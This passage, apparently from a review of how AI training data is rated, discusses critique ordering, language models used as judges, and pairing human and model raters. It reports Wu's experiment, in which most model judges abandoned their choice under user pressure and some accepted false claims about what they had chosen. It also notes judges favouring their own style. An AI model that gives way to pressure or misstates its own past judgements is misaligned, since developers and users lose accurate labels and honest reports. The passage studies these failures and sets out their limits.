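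One way to reduce this risk is to show the critique only after the rater has recorded a judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order for AI advice in general because it keeps people from anchoring on the advice. The first judgement also shows how much the rater catches unaided, and a second judgement, made after reading the critique, shows what the critique adds. However, every item takes longer to rate this way.

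### Replacing raters with models

A developer could also avoid relying on human attention by having models choose between the responses. A model that judges each pair in a fresh conversation can't get bored or carry over expectations from earlier pairs. It can have other weaknesses, though, and Wu tested fifteen models for two of them.

Each model compared 200 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, chose one from each pair and explained why. The next message took one of three forms. In one condition, Wu calmly told the model that it had chosen the response it had rejected. In another, Wu correctly stated its choice but added, "I think Response [opposite] is much better. I think you should reconsider." In the control condition, Wu stated the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

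Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim about their choice at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Some of this apparent self-knowledge came from rereading the explanation in their first answer. When that answer was only a letter, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three others' rates also rose significantly.

Under social pressure, the models switched to the opposite view at a median rate of 91.4%. That figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error combined the pressure with a false claim for the other two. Wu's human participants failed to notice 91% of swaps, but the similarity is a coincidence, since they overlooked a change that nobody mentioned, while the models gave in to an open request. Wu didn't put people under the same pressure, so the experiment can't show that models are more compliant than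 human raters.

Wu's experiment doesn't show that 91.4% of model-made labels would be wrong. A developer who uses a model as a judge has no reason to argue with its choices, and some of the first choices may have deserved reconsidering. Several of the models Wu tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old. The more relevant worry is that the transcript being judged often contains a user's opinion, and a judge that gives way to Wu's opinion might also favour a response that gives way to the user's. Wu's experiment didn't test this.

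Model judges can also have shared and lasting biases, like human raters who have all drifted the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a judge may score responses in its own style higher and so pass that style on to the model being trained. Replacing the judge can introduce a different problem. Across 33 models, Sachdeva and Boudol found that the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). Upgrading the judge mid-project could therefore shift the labels suddenly, as drift among human raters might over months, and hidden repeats would be just as useful for detecting the shift.

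People and language models may be more useful together, because they struggle with different cases. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch models to the ratings that eight people and 17 fairly small language models gave 1,600 news summaries on four qualities, including coherence and consistency. They estimated how hard each quality of each summary was to judge from how far the ratings strayed from the fitted model's predictions. Across these 6,400 cases, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for language models was only 0.145. Consistency was much more often hard for the language models than for the people, while coherence was more often hard for the people. Cong and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that are easy for them but hard for language models. This would spare raters many routine items,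 but it would also determine how often they see a flaw, so a developer would still have to check that they were catching the flaws in the items they received.
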